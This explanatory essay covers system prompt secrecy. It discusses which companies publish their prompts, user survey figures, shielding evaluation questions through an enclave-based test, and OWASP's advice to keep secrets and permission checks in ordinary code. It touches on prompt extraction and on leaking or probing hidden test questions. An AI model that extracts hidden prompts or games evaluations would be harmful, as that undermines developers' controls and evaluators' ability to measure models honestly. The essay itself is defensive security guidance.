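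Anthropic has published the system prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024, and its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated November 9, shows it still does. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that these prompts don't apply to the API. Willison notes that the company doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork. In April 2026 he also found that the published prompts left out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which Claude listed when asked.

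xAI's practice has been uneven too. One of its engineers, Igor Babuschkin, had written that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked Grok to do. But Willison reports that Grok 4 Heavy refused to show its prompt and, when asked, confirmed that it had instructions not to.

Outsiders can't easily check that a published prompt is complete, because comparing answers will probably miss a rule that rarely applies. The AI Futures Project relies on the law instead. It argues that regulators and investors punish lies more harshly than silence, and it wants protection for employees who report a secret specification.

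Even an incomplete prompt can be informative, especially if the company also publishes earlier versions. Willison compared versions and found that Anthropic had added a long section against reproducing song lyrics, within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company. Neumann and colleagues found an earlier change to the instructions on creative writing. Claude's prompt had allowed sexual or violent themes within limits, but a few months later it prohibited graphic sexual or violent content.

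Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 users. Some transparency about system prompts was definitely wanted by 67.9%, while 21.1% said it depended on the situation and 11% wanted none. But 72.5% also accepted security risks as a valid argument against disclosure. The full prompt was the most popular option to disclose (27.0% of choices), followed by a summary (22.8%). A summary could tell customers that the shop's assistant sends large claims to staff but leave out the limit.

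### Competitors and unseen tests

A company that has spent months improving its prompt can delay competitors by keeping it secret, because they then have to extract the prompt or imitate the assistant's behavior. Imitation is easy when the rules are simple but hard when there is a long list of rare exceptions. The delay may be enough for a company that keeps revising its prompt. Secrecy is a sensible precaution as long as nothing important fails when the prompt leaks.

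Secrecy matters more for test questions, because a leak can make the test worthless. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites a study by Schaeffer and colleagues in which models scored higher when test material had contaminated their training data. Test questions are also easier to protect than a refund rule. A model needs them only while taking the test, so they never have to be in a customer product's context.

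But the model's developer may see the questions, because outside evaluators usually send them through the developer's own service, which receives them as readable text. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but developers almost never share the weights of their leading models.

In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which neither side saw the other's secrets. The test questions were unused ones from AILuminate, a set of safety tests. The encrypted questions and the model's weights went into an *enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose memory the computer's owner can't read. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results, then gave Google a confidential report. Neither side published a score.

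The arrangement still required some trust in Google. According to MINT Research, AVERI had agreed that some of Google's code would remain closed to inspection. Google's own services also signed and verified the evidence of which code was running. According to the technical report on the test, the computing overhead was under 5%, and most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review.

Test results can also reveal information about hidden questions. A developer that could submit hundreds of versions of a model and get an exact score for each would learn which changes raised the score, even without seeing a question. Evaluators can limit this by reporting few details and changing the questions. AILuminate keeps questions in reserve for this purpose.

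### Moving secrets into ordinary code

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It argues that the real mistakes are putting sensitive data in the prompt and relying on the model to enforce permissions. It adds that users can work out many of an application's restrictions by using it, even if they never see the prompt's wording.

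Leaking a transaction limit is dangerous only if the model alone enforces it, which is the design OWASP advises against. Yet one of OWASP's examples seems to treat the leak itself as the danger. In it, a bank's prompt gives a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and OWASP warns that an attacker who learns this could get around the limit. Knowing the limit doesn't help anyone exceed it if the bank's payment system rejects larger transactions.

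The shop can follow this advice by moving its discount code out of the prompt. When a customer types a code, the assistant passes it to a small program, which replies only that the code is valid or invalid. The assistant can't reveal the discount code because it has never received it, so an attacker has to guess. If the program locks an account after five wrong codes, an attacker has a 5 in a million chance of success with one account, and still only 50 in a million with ten.

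The refund limit can also go into a program that looks up what the customer paid, compares the claim with the limit, and either issues the refund or refers the claim to staff. A customer can then no longer talk the assistant into paying $900. They can still work out the limit from ten decisions, but knowing it doesn't let them exceed it, so the shop could even publish it.

Publishing the limit might encourage false claims for $149. To discourage them, the program could send one in 20 small claims to staff at random. The shop can announce this rule too, because customers still won't know which claims staff will check.

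Passwords and access keys belong in the program that uses them. If the assistant needs an order's status, it sends a request to a program that holds the password for the order database. That program must also check access, so that customers can see only their own orders. If tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends giving the tasks to separate agents, each with only the access it needs.

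Developers should keep unseen test questions out of the prompt, even as examples of what to refuse. A list of dangerous details is safer in a separate program that checks the assistant's answers and can only allow or block them. That program can't output the list, although its decisions still reveal something about the list's contents.

Some instructions have to stay in the prompt because they call for the model's judgment, such as how to respond to an angry customer or when to ask a follow-up question about a vague complaint. The shop should write these assuming that customers will read them.
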